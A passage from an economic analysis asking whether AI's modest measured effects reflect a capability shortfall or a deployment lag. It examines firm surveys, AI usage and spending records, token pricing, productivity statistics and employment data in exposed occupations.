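The percentages fell slightly, but they apply to a much larger group. Around 5% of all firms used AI in the first round and 18% in the second, so the share of all firms that had cut jobs because of AI rose from roughly 0.13% to 0.36%. Part of that increase comes from the broader definition of use. Tabarrok found essentially the same result after weighting by employment, which helps check for big cuts at a few large employers that a count of firms might miss. In Britain, only 4% of the businesses that use AI said it had reduced their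 headcount, according to The Next Web's account of official figures for June 2026.

In the second round, 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, which helps explain why the effects are so small. About 15% had trained staff, a similar share had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. This is what a deployment lag would look like in its early stages. It also makes the J-curve a weaker explanation for disappointing productivity, because most of these firms weren't reorganising.

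### Why firms say they don't use AI

The most direct way to tell missing capability from slow deployment is to ask firms that don't use AI why they don't. The Census Bureau asked this of firms that had no plans to use AI in the next six months, and let them choose several answers. The shares below are for North Carolina and come from a summary by the state's Department of Commerce. Smith finds in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that the state's results closely track the national ones.

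| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | Missing capability, if the firm is right |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | Missing capability |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | Slow deployment |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22% | Mostly slow deployment |
| Too expensive | 7% | Slow deployment, if the cost is in setting it up |
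| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | Slow deployment |

Whether these answers point to missing capability depends almost entirely on how the first row, "not applicable", is interpreted. Taken at face value, they strongly do. A roofing company may say AI doesn't apply to it because no model can fix a roof, and it would be right about most of its work. But it also writes quotes and chases unpaid invoices, and 85% of the firms whose staff use generative AI use it for writing or editing. If the roofer spends two hours a week on paperwork and AI would save one of them, "not applicable" means "not worth the bother". A robot that could fix roofs would make AI much more useful to the company, while better office software would add very little.

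European figures appear to contradict the American ones. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), gives the European Union's official statistics for 2025. Among firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but weren't using it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited data protection. Only 18% said AI wouldn't be useful.

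Most of the contradiction could come from which firms answered the question. Suppose that of 100 firms that don't use AI, 55 never considered it because they saw no use for it, and 45 considered it, including eight that decided it wouldn't be useful. Then 63% of all non-users see no use for AI, as in North Carolina, but only 18% of those that considered it do, as in Europe. On this reading, most non-users never considered AI, and those that did mostly ran into deployment problems. That favours a lag, although firms that consider AI probably have more use for it to begin with.

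British firms gave both kinds of reason for not adopting AI. In the government's 2025 survey, 16% of firms used AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to, according to Technopolis, which helped run the survey. The official write-up, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), found that the most common barriers were a lack of identified need and limited skills.

The government then repeated the survey, partly to find out whether the barriers had changed. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses. A second wave can show whether complaints about accuracy are fading as models improve. But the report appeared in October and the last interview took place on 21 April, so even these answers are about older models.

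### What respondents don't know

The person who fills in a survey may not know whether colleagues use AI. In the Census survey covering late September 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said they used AI and 63.0% said they didn't, which leaves about 9% who presumably didn't know. If all of those businesses were using AI, the share of users would be 37%.

Some of the use that managers miss is unofficial. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The first figure can be high even if few employees use chatbots. In a company of 1,000 people where each has a 1% chance of using one, somebody almost certainly does. North Carolina's figures show a smaller gap. There, 23%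 of businesses report that their employees use AI, and 19% report that the business does. Even that gap may be overstated, because the question about employees covers six months and the question about the business covers only two weeks.

Surveys reveal even less about how much firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that use it do so in three or fewer business functions, but using AI in a function could mean anything from writing one email a week to automating a sales department. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spent about $7,450. A survey would count either kind of firm as one adopter.

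Respondents know least about what the newest models can do. "Lack of knowledge" was tied for second among the reasons firms gave in North Carolina, and firms that don't realise they lack knowledge will have chosen another reason. One answer on the Census questionnaire, that previous or current use of AI "did not meet expectations", implies some experience. But the questionnaire has no question about which tool the firm tried, or when.

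## What usage and spending records show

The company that runs a chatbot knows which model answered each message, when, and at what length, and card companies know who paid. Unlike surveys, their records don't depend on what respondents know. But the records don't cover work people did without AI, so anyone using them to measure a deployment lag must also estimate how much of that work AI could have done.

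### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic presented a measure they call observed exposure. They started from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. For each task, they combined an outside rating of whether language models could help with it and Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models.

The ratings come from a 2023 study led by Tyna Eloundou. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that speedup would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory counted a feasible task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude completely and half weight to tasks where Claude assists them. They then averaged the results for each occupation,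 weighting each task by the time it takes.

In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratings put 94% of the work within reach of language models, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero observed exposure because their tasks hardly appeared in the data.

Part of the 61-point gap comes from the weighting, which counts assistive use at half, rather than from a deployment lag. If people in these jobs used Claude for everything it could speed up, but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be 47%, or half of 94%. That would leave a 47-point gap even though nobody had been slow to adopt. Similarly, observed exposure of 33% could mean that Claude is involved in anywhere from 33% to 66% of the work.

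The 94% is also a judgement about what models could do, and nobody tested it by having a model do the tasks. Such judgements can be badly wrong, as the programmers' were in METR's first trial. Some of the gap could therefore exist because models can't do the tasks well enough, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its paper gives the example of authorising drug refills, which has the top rating but never appeared in the Claude data. That absence could be due to the law, pharmacy software, or a model that makes too many mistakes.

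Other errors work in the opposite direction. The ratings reflect models from early 2023, so today's models can probably do some of the tasks that scored 0. The records also leave out people who use ChatGPT or another rival for the same work. And a task can count as covered even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand. The gap helps show where to look for a lag, but it doesn't measure its size.

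### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang". Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates this gap by comparing how subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan use reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. A power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many as the median user. Power users also use almost three times as many per message, so they ask for harder work as well as more of it. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

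Everyone in the main comparison pays the same price for the same models, so neither cost nor access can explain the difference in usage. But people have different jobs. An analyst with ten difficult questions a week would use about ten times as many tokens as a florist with one, even if both were getting everything they could from ChatGPT.

The ratio also doesn't measure capability. If OpenAI released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow by OpenAI's definition, but the ratio would still be seven. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the limit of what the tools can do.

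The report contains better evidence of a lag. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some may have no data to analyse, but it is hard to believe that 12% of office workers never need to look anything up. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, its test of office work. This is demonstrated performance, but the tasks were tidy and had clear instructions.

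AI companies have a commercial interest in how people interpret the gap. A lag would mean that the product already works and customers should buy more of it, along with training, whereas a shortfall would mean that customers might do better to wait. OpenAI's report goes on to promote OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from other sources that the typical user would benefit from behaving like a power user, though it is not a reason to doubt the usage figures.

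### Use across countries and occupations

An independent study seemed to find no lag, at least between countries. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two Claude models rate how much of each of the 18,796 O*NET tasks an AI agent could take over. Weighting the results by employment in 146 countries, they estimated that 35.2% of working time goes on tasks people could at least partly delegate, but only 2.5% goes on tasks an agent could do from start to finish.

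Before collecting the ratings, the researchers predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs allowed. The data didn't support this. Across 101 countries, the share of delegable work and the use of Claude per working-age person had a correlation of 0.86, and middle-income countries were no further behind than rich ones. The researchers concluded that use has so far kept pace with delegable work.

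But a correlation shows only whether two things rise together. Suppose people in three countries could delegate 20%, 40% and 60% of their work to AI, but actually delegate 2%, 4% and 6%. The correlation would be 1, even though each country delegates only a tenth of what it could. The study's test for a gap has the same limitation, because it puts both measures on a common scale with an average of zero, which removes any lag that all countries share.

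Income may also explain much of the correlation. Rich countries have more office jobs, which suit AI, and their residents can more easily afford it. The delegable share correlates at about 0.84 with the logarithm of income per person, almost as high as its correlation with use. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that middle-income countries don't have an unusually long lag, but it doesn't measure the lag that all countries share.

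Across occupations, the correlation between delegable work and AI use is 0.69, so delegability accounts for a little under half of the variation in use. Regulation, habit and uneven model performance could explain much of the rest.

Like Anthropic's measure, the index relies on ratings, and these were sensitive to the instructions. When a prompt described one of the Claude models as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57%. People who rated a sample of 300 tasks judged that an agent could fully do 50 of them. The Claude models rated 42 of those 50 one level lower, mostly on the grounds that a person would still need to check the result. Telling a shortfall in capability from a lag in deployment depends largely on whether that check is needed, and collecting more ratings won't settle the question.

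The new ratings also rank occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 ratings (a correlation of 0.93), even though AI agents became far more capable between the two. The order in which jobs suit AI may have barely changed, or raters may mostly go by whether the work is done on a computer.

### Growth inside firms that already pay

Company records are better for tracking how use changes within the same firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, between January 2024 and March 2026. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

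The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June, the number grew about fourfold. If the June total was 1, the March total was 7, with about 4 from existing customers and 3 from new ones. About half of the increase therefore came from existing customers using it more.

Some of this growth may come from longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that answers grew about 2.2 times longer each year, or 1.8 times longer over nine months. If that applied here, a fourfold rise in tokens would mean only about 2.2 times as many answers, which is still rapid growth for firms that had already adopted the product.

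Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of firms at once, whenever they had adopted the product. If firms were simply learning to use it, those that started in early 2024 would have sped up a year before those that started in early 2025. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly. A better model is an obvious candidate, and would mean that capability had been holding firms back. But the cause could also have been publicity, a change to the product, or a new model that wrote more in reply to the same questions. Counting messages as well as tokens would help rule out the last of these.

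The records also support part of the case for a deployment lag. Among US public companies, adopters had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for other firms, and had previously spent more on research and organisation. This fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment. However, the link between adoption and past spending on organisation weakened and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. Large firms were more likely to adopt but used the product less per employee, perhaps because only some of their departments had it.

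Within firms, early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user, while managers and executives sent fewer. Surveys of firms often rely on answers from senior people, who may be among those who use AI least. But more messages don't necessarily mean more valuable work, since one question from an executive about a merger could matter more than a trainee's fifty requests to tidy up emails.

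### Users who stay with a model

*State of AI*, the study of over 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, treats a lasting group of early users as a sign that a model has made new work feasible. It calls this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella, because customers stay with the first model that fits their problem. For GPT-4o mini, the group that joined at its launch in July 2024 kept using it, while later groups quickly left. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that a new model is probably no more capable than its rivals if no such group forms.

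*State of AI* counts a user as retained if they return to the model at all in a given month. A company could move 99% of its work to a newer model, leave one old program running, and still count as retained. This probably explains why 40% of users in some early groups remained after five months, even though Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the latest version within two months.

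Loyalty to an old model could even be a sign of a plateau, because customers would have little reason to leave if later models were barely better. Continued use by early customers would then show that progress had slowed after the model came out, but not whether the model had been a breakthrough.

The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash also fits the theory poorly. No lasting group of early users formed around this model, which by the study's reasoning suggests that it solved no important new problem. Yet Fradkin found that its release seemed to bring new demand to OpenRouter. The model may have been cheap enough to make some work affordable for the first time, and customers may then have moved that work to an even cheaper rival. A better test would track each customer's total use across all models. If it rose when they adopted the new model and stayed higher after they left it, new work had probably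 become feasible.

### What consumers pay for

Card records cover payments to rival AI companies, so they can show customers switching from one to another. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 billion transactions by 174 million US consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of the consumers were paying at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers were on basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

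Personal spending on AI is a poor measure of adoption, because it leaves out free accounts and anything an employer pays for. About 40% of US adults use generative AI, according to Narayanan's slides, and most of them evidently don't pay for it themselves. The free versions may do enough for them, or the paid versions may not be enough of an improvement to be worth $20.

Each provider kept only 20% to 45% of its customers for a year, a smaller share than many other subscription businesses keep. The customers who left may have been disappointed with AI, or they may only have changed providers. Suppose two companies have 100 subscribers each, and over a year 70 people move in each direction. Both companies retain 30% of their customers, yet all 200 people still pay for AI. Retention and total subscriptions would be the same if those 140 people had given up on AI and newcomers had replaced them.

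Egan and colleagues also found that more people switched AI products around major model releases. This is some evidence against a plateau, since customers would have less reason to switch if new models were no better. But it is much weaker evidence than growth in total use, because a person who cancels ChatGPT and uses Claude for the same emails has found a product they prefer but is using AI for no more work than before.

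People also switch models when none has improved. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an August 2026 post from OpenRouter, reports that when two OpenAI models were offered at a discount, their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. Someone who saw only the two models' usage might have mistaken the effect of the discount for an improvement in capability.

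In the card study's model of demand, consumers increasingly treat AI services as interchangeable. This can happen even while capability is rising, because two companies whose AI models improve at the same rate will remain close substitutes however good the models become.

### Why spending can stay flat while use grows

Falling prices make spending records even harder to interpret. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month at $3 per million, for a total of $300. A year later the price has fallen to $1 per million, and the company buys 300 million tokens a month. It still spends $300, but gets three times as many tokens.

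Even then, the company may not be doing more with AI. The table shows three ways to reach the same token count, average price and spending.

| | At the start | More tasks | Longer answers | Cheaper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens | 100 million | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
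| Average price per million | $3 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Spending | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

With longer answers, the company completes no more tasks than before, and each task still costs 0.3 cents. The answers may be better or just longer. In the last column, no model's price has changed. The company sends 50 million tokens to its old model at $3 per million and 250 million to a cheaper one at 60 cents per million, so it pays an average of $1 per million.

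Economists summarise how buyers respond to price with the elasticity of demand. For large changes, one can estimate it as

elasticity = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(old price / new price)

In the example this is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, the value at which spending stays the same. As prices fall, spending rises if the value is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The formula attributes all growth in quantity to the lower price, so it can be very misleading when the market is growing for other reasons. If tokens would have tripled anyway because more firms were adopting AI, and the price happened to fall by 20%, the formula would give 4.9, even though the lower price had no effect.

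The same problem affects much larger totals. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, points out that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but token prices have fallen almost as fast. Dubach concludes that cheaper tokens don't increase AI revenue by themselves. This is a warning for data-centre investors, but it isn't evidence that people have stopped finding uses for AI.

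### Did spending stall in November 2026?

In late November 2026, several commentators reported that spending on AI had stopped growing. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, wrote that token spending was "flatlining". Many people had expected AI to follow the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase total coal use. Kedrosky thought this effect was fading, with the elasticity of demand falling toward zero.

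The reports come from figures that OpenRouter published that month, which are summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% from the previous four, while growth in spending rounded to zero. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November.

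Elasticity was therefore approaching 1, where spending is flat, rather than approaching zero, where cheaper tokens would have led to no extra use. The average four-week growth rate since January shows what had changed.

| Change over four weeks | Average since January | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tokens | +40% | +39% |
| Average price | −14% | −28% |
| Spending | +20% | 0% |

Token use was growing at about its average rate for the year. Spending stalled because the average price was falling twice as fast. Measured elasticity also dropped, but the formula automatically gives a lower number when token use grows at a steady rate and prices fall faster. The drop therefore doesn't show that customers had run out of uses for cheaper tokens.

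Much of the fall in price probably came from customers moving to cheaper models. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-source models had gone from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half. The last column of the worked example shows the same shift on a smaller scale. If these models do acceptable work, their lower cost counts as a gain in capability.

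Whether spending appears to have stalled also depends on which weeks one compares. EconoTimes reported earlier that paid token use rose by 79% from October to November while the average price fell by 39%, which means spending rose by about 9% (1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09). One flat four-week comparison is weak evidence of a trend, as readers of Ramp's monthly index found in 2025.

OpenRouter is only one part of the market, as Kedrosky also noted, and most of its users are developers. According to EconoTimes, the spending figures exclude subscriptions, free models, purchases directly from AI companies and customers who use their own accounts with those companies. A customer that grew large enough to negotiate a contract directly with Anthropic would drop out of the figures just as its spending became more important.

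Spending outside OpenRouter had been growing quickly. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that businesses in Ramp's data used 85 times as many tokens in November 2026 as in January 2025 and spent 29 times as much. Those figures imply that the price per token fell to about a third of its starting level, but the price series Tunguz gives fell only to 46%, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending could still have slowed in the last few weeks of the period, but the Ramp and Anthropic figures make OpenRouter a doubtful guide to total spending.

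Tunguz notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost of a task in November 2025. Some of those sales may have come from customers leaving rivals. The model was also more capable than the one it replaced, so revenue alone does not show how much of the jump came from the lower cost.

A plateau could produce figures like OpenRouter's. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper rivals would catch up, customers would switch to them, and spending could stall while token use kept growing. But the same would happen if the best models were improving quickly and the cheaper ones had become good enough for most of what OpenRouter's customers do. The spending figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The best score on Epoch AI's index reached a record that same month, which favours the second.

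Usage and spending records are more informative about whether cost is holding back use. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenRouter data, says that large companies tended to keep the savings from cheaper tokens, while growing companies that had built their main products around AI tended to use more. If large companies had many useful tasks that were only waiting for a lower price, they would have spent the savings on those tasks. Their behaviour suggests that something other than price was limiting them. The models may not have been good enough for the remaining work, or the companies may not have reorganised to use them.

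Company policies can also change token use and spending while the models stay the same. Fortune (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees race to use more AI because firms such as Meta and Amazon encourage it. This raises token counts whether or not the extra tokens are useful. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Such a cap can flatten a company's spending even if its staff want to use more AI and the models keep improving.

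Uber's cap could indicate a lag or a shortfall, depending on what the tokens were producing. If another $500 of tokens would save an engineer $1,000 worth of time, the cap is limiting use of a capability that already exists at an acceptable cost. If it would save only $300 worth, the AI isn't yet good enough or cheap enough for that work, and Uber is right to wait. Uber's payment records would show the same $1,500 in both cases.

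## What productivity and employment statistics show

Usage and spending records show how much AI people buy and run, but not whether they produce more with it. Official statistics on output and jobs cover that, and the latest look encouraging. US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), although manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3%.

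An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Actual growth in the quarter was about 0.9%. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

### Why one quarter is weak evidence

Productivity growth ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% in the ten quarters from early 2024 to mid-2026, according to the September release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It averaged 2.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a reading of 3.6% is well within the normal range.

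Many of these swings have nothing to do with technology. Suppose a factory's orders fall by 5% for three months and the owner keeps all the staff. Output per hour falls by 5%, then recovers when the orders return, though nobody has become better or worse at their job. Something similar may have happened in 2025. Output fell slightly in the first quarter while hours held steady, and productivity then grew at annual rates of 4.2% and 5.2% in the next two quarters.

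The bureau also revises its figures as better data arrive. The table below uses the bureau's releases, Quartz (2026) for the June revision, and a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), for the November revision.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% in June, back to 0.8% by September |
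| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the 2.8% figure in March 2026, growth at the end of 2025 looked strong. Six months later it looked mediocre. Measuring growth over a full year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In January the Bureau put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9%, and by September that figure had risen to 2.5%.

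### Whether AI caused the pickup

Productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Economists disagree about whether AI explains any of the improvement.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. The main reason it gives is that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread. As a rough check, the bureau's figures imply growth of about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to early 2024, when only about 5% of US firms used AI, and about 2.3% a year from then to mid-2026. So more than half of the rise from 1.5% came before AI could have contributed much.

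Bontadini and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the earlier growth. They attribute about half of US labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to the production and use of software. Software here includes AI, but the acceleration began five years before ChatGPT was released.

Carollo and colleagues published in November 2026 but did most of their analysis in June, so they don't cover the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually, and claim only that these effects are hard to find in the data so far.

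In a February 2026 article in the Financial Times, Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea of the productivity J-curve, suggested that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. He pointed out that job growth for 2025 had been revised down sharply, while output had kept growing. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

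Later data have weakened this case. The September release puts growth in 2025 at 2.1% on annual averages, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Growth on annual averages was 3.0% in 2024, so it slowed in a year when AI use rose quickly. Ordinary swings could hide a modest gain from AI, so the slowdown doesn't refute Brynjolfsson, but the national figures alone give little reason to prefer his explanation.

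More promising evidence comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010. In the whole economy, it grew by 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%.

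The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that in early 2024 each of them produced about four times as much as the average US worker, which would make the sector about 7% of the economy. Six extra points of growth in a sector that size add roughly 0.4 points to overall growth, a little under half of the recent improvement over the average. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the figures use 2017 prices and the sector's prices have since fallen relative to others.

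The St. Louis Fed says only that AI is a possible cause. The sector's growth is hard to interpret because the sector sells AI as well as using it. If a data-centre company with 100 staff doubles its servers and rents them all out, its output per worker doubles. That growth comes from buying equipment, and would look the same whether customers used the servers productively or wasted them.

Early in 2026 Torsten Sløk, the Apollo economist whose chart caused the false alarm about large firms in 2025, argued that AI was not showing up in employment or productivity data, or in the profit margins of large US companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. By October he was warning that AI was giving many firms no financial payoff, and mainstream companies were pulling back on AI spending, according to *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026).

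But profits are a poor measure of productivity. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by 5%, and competition forces prices down by the same amount, margins barely change and customers get the whole benefit. Sløk's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI has made most companies richer, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has made them more productive.

Managers' accounts are also not enough to tell a plateau from a lag. Firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

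### What the national accounts miss, and what they count early

AI could also be affecting the economy more than the statistics show. In a working paper described in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels ask whether measuring AI requires completely rethinking economic statistics or only better data in particular areas.

Free services are the most familiar gap in the statistics. About half of US adults used AI outside work in 2025, and most of them paid nothing, according to 金融界's summary of the Federal Reserve Board paper. If 130 million people each got $500 a year of value from free AI, GDP would leave out about $65 billion of value, equal to 0.2% of GDP. The gap is smaller for free AI used at work, because if a chatbot helps a plumber fit in more jobs, GDP includes those jobs. But the main productivity series excludes government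 and non-profit organisations, so faster work at a state school or a charity hospital would not appear in it.

Statisticians can also mistake product improvements for inflation. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $100 to $110 because of a new feature that is worth $10 to customers. Customers are getting 10% more for 10% more money, but a statistician who overlooks the feature will record 10% inflation and no growth.

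Cloud computing affects which industries seem to benefit from AI. Suppose two identical design firms each sell $1.1 million of work a year. One owns its AI servers, which wear out at a cost of $100,000 a year, and the other rents the same computing power for $100,000. Accountants subtract the rental from the second firm's output as a running cost, but they don't subtract wear on the first firm's servers, so the first firm adds $1.1 million to GDP and the second adds $1 million. Bontadini and colleagues warn that this treatment inflates the apparent gains of software producers relative to their customers. It could explain a little of why both the St. Louis Fed and Sløk find the benefits of AI mainly in technology.

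Productivity statistics also leave out most of the reorganisation behind the J-curve. But most AI-using firms in the Census survey hadn't reorganised, so the amount left out is probably still small.

Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's summary. Carollo and colleagues expect related investment to reach an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2% of GDP. They estimate that about half of the money goes on imports.

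A $10 billion data centre with $5 billion of imported equipment adds $10 billion to investment and $5 billion to imports, so GDP rises by $5 billion. GDP would rise by the same amount if the data centre were never used. Labour productivity rises during construction only if the people building the centre produce more per hour than the average worker. Data centres may also displace other construction, which would offset some of the GDP gain. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that lower housing investment is, for now, offsetting the upward pressure that data centres put on interest rates.

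### Whether mismeasurement could hide a boom

The best-known case against blaming mismeasurement for an earlier productivity slowdown is the economist Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Syverson estimated that weak productivity growth after 2004 had reduced US output by at least $3 trillion a year by 2015. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if smartphones and free websites had supplied most of that output and it was missing from the statistics.

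Syverson found several problems with the idea that the productivity slowdown reflects uncounted output. Estimates of the uncounted value of digital services fell far short of the $3 trillion in missing output. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology. And if the missing output had come from the industries that made the technology, their true growth would have had to be several times the official figure, which he thought implausible.

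The first objection still rules out a hidden boom, because an uncounted $65 billion is far too small to be one. But Syverson was asking whether errors could explain a very large shortfall, and errors too small to matter in his calculation could still hide a small gain from AI. An error of 0.2% of GDP could be as large as AI's whole effect so far.

His objection about growth rates is also weaker for AI, because Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of more than 2,000% a year makes it easier to believe that true growth is far above the official rate. But AI is still a small part of the economy. Mismeasurement is therefore a reason not to treat small measured gains as exact, but it doesn't justify assuming that large gains are hidden.

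### Jobs and wages in exposed occupations

Employment statistics by occupation can reveal more than national totals, because researchers can compare occupations that use AI a lot with those that don't. In a study that Carollo and colleagues cite, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, with few layoffs.

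A relative fall of 16% could mean that employment dropped by 6% in the exposed group and grew by 12% in the comparison group, so it doesn't show that 16% of these jobs disappeared. The comparison with older colleagues makes a slump in the whole occupation a less likely explanation, but firms often cut junior hiring first in a downturn.

The evidence also varies by country. *AI and jobs*, a September 2025 research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that US firms adopting AI cut their hiring of junior staff by 13%, while studies in Denmark found effects smaller than 1%. If models can replace junior workers, Danish employers may have been slower to use them that way, or may face different economic conditions. Given its date, the review covers older models.

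In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Sløk (2026) compared wages and employment in occupations that scored at least 50% on Anthropic's observed exposure measure with those in other occupations, before and after 2023. Their sample covered 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wages in the exposed occupations ended up nearly 7% lower than if they had kept pace with wages in the others. They found no statistically significant change in employment.

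The 95% confidence interval for the employment result runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so the study can't rule out large job losses. Edlich and Sløk acknowledge that the labour market was still adjusting after the pandemic, which could explain some of the wage gap.

They interpret the lower wages as a sign that firms are keeping the gains from AI. This can be consistent with Sløk's view that most firms have seen no payoff, because the amounts are small. The exposed occupations employ 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of the workforce, who lose an estimated $28 billion a year in pay. Even if employers kept all of that money, it would be less than 0.1% of GDP, which few investors would notice in company profits.

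### How large an effect would have to be

A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to do before it stood out in the national figures. The gain in output per hour is approximately

share of hours spent using AI × time saved per hour of use × share of saved time that becomes output

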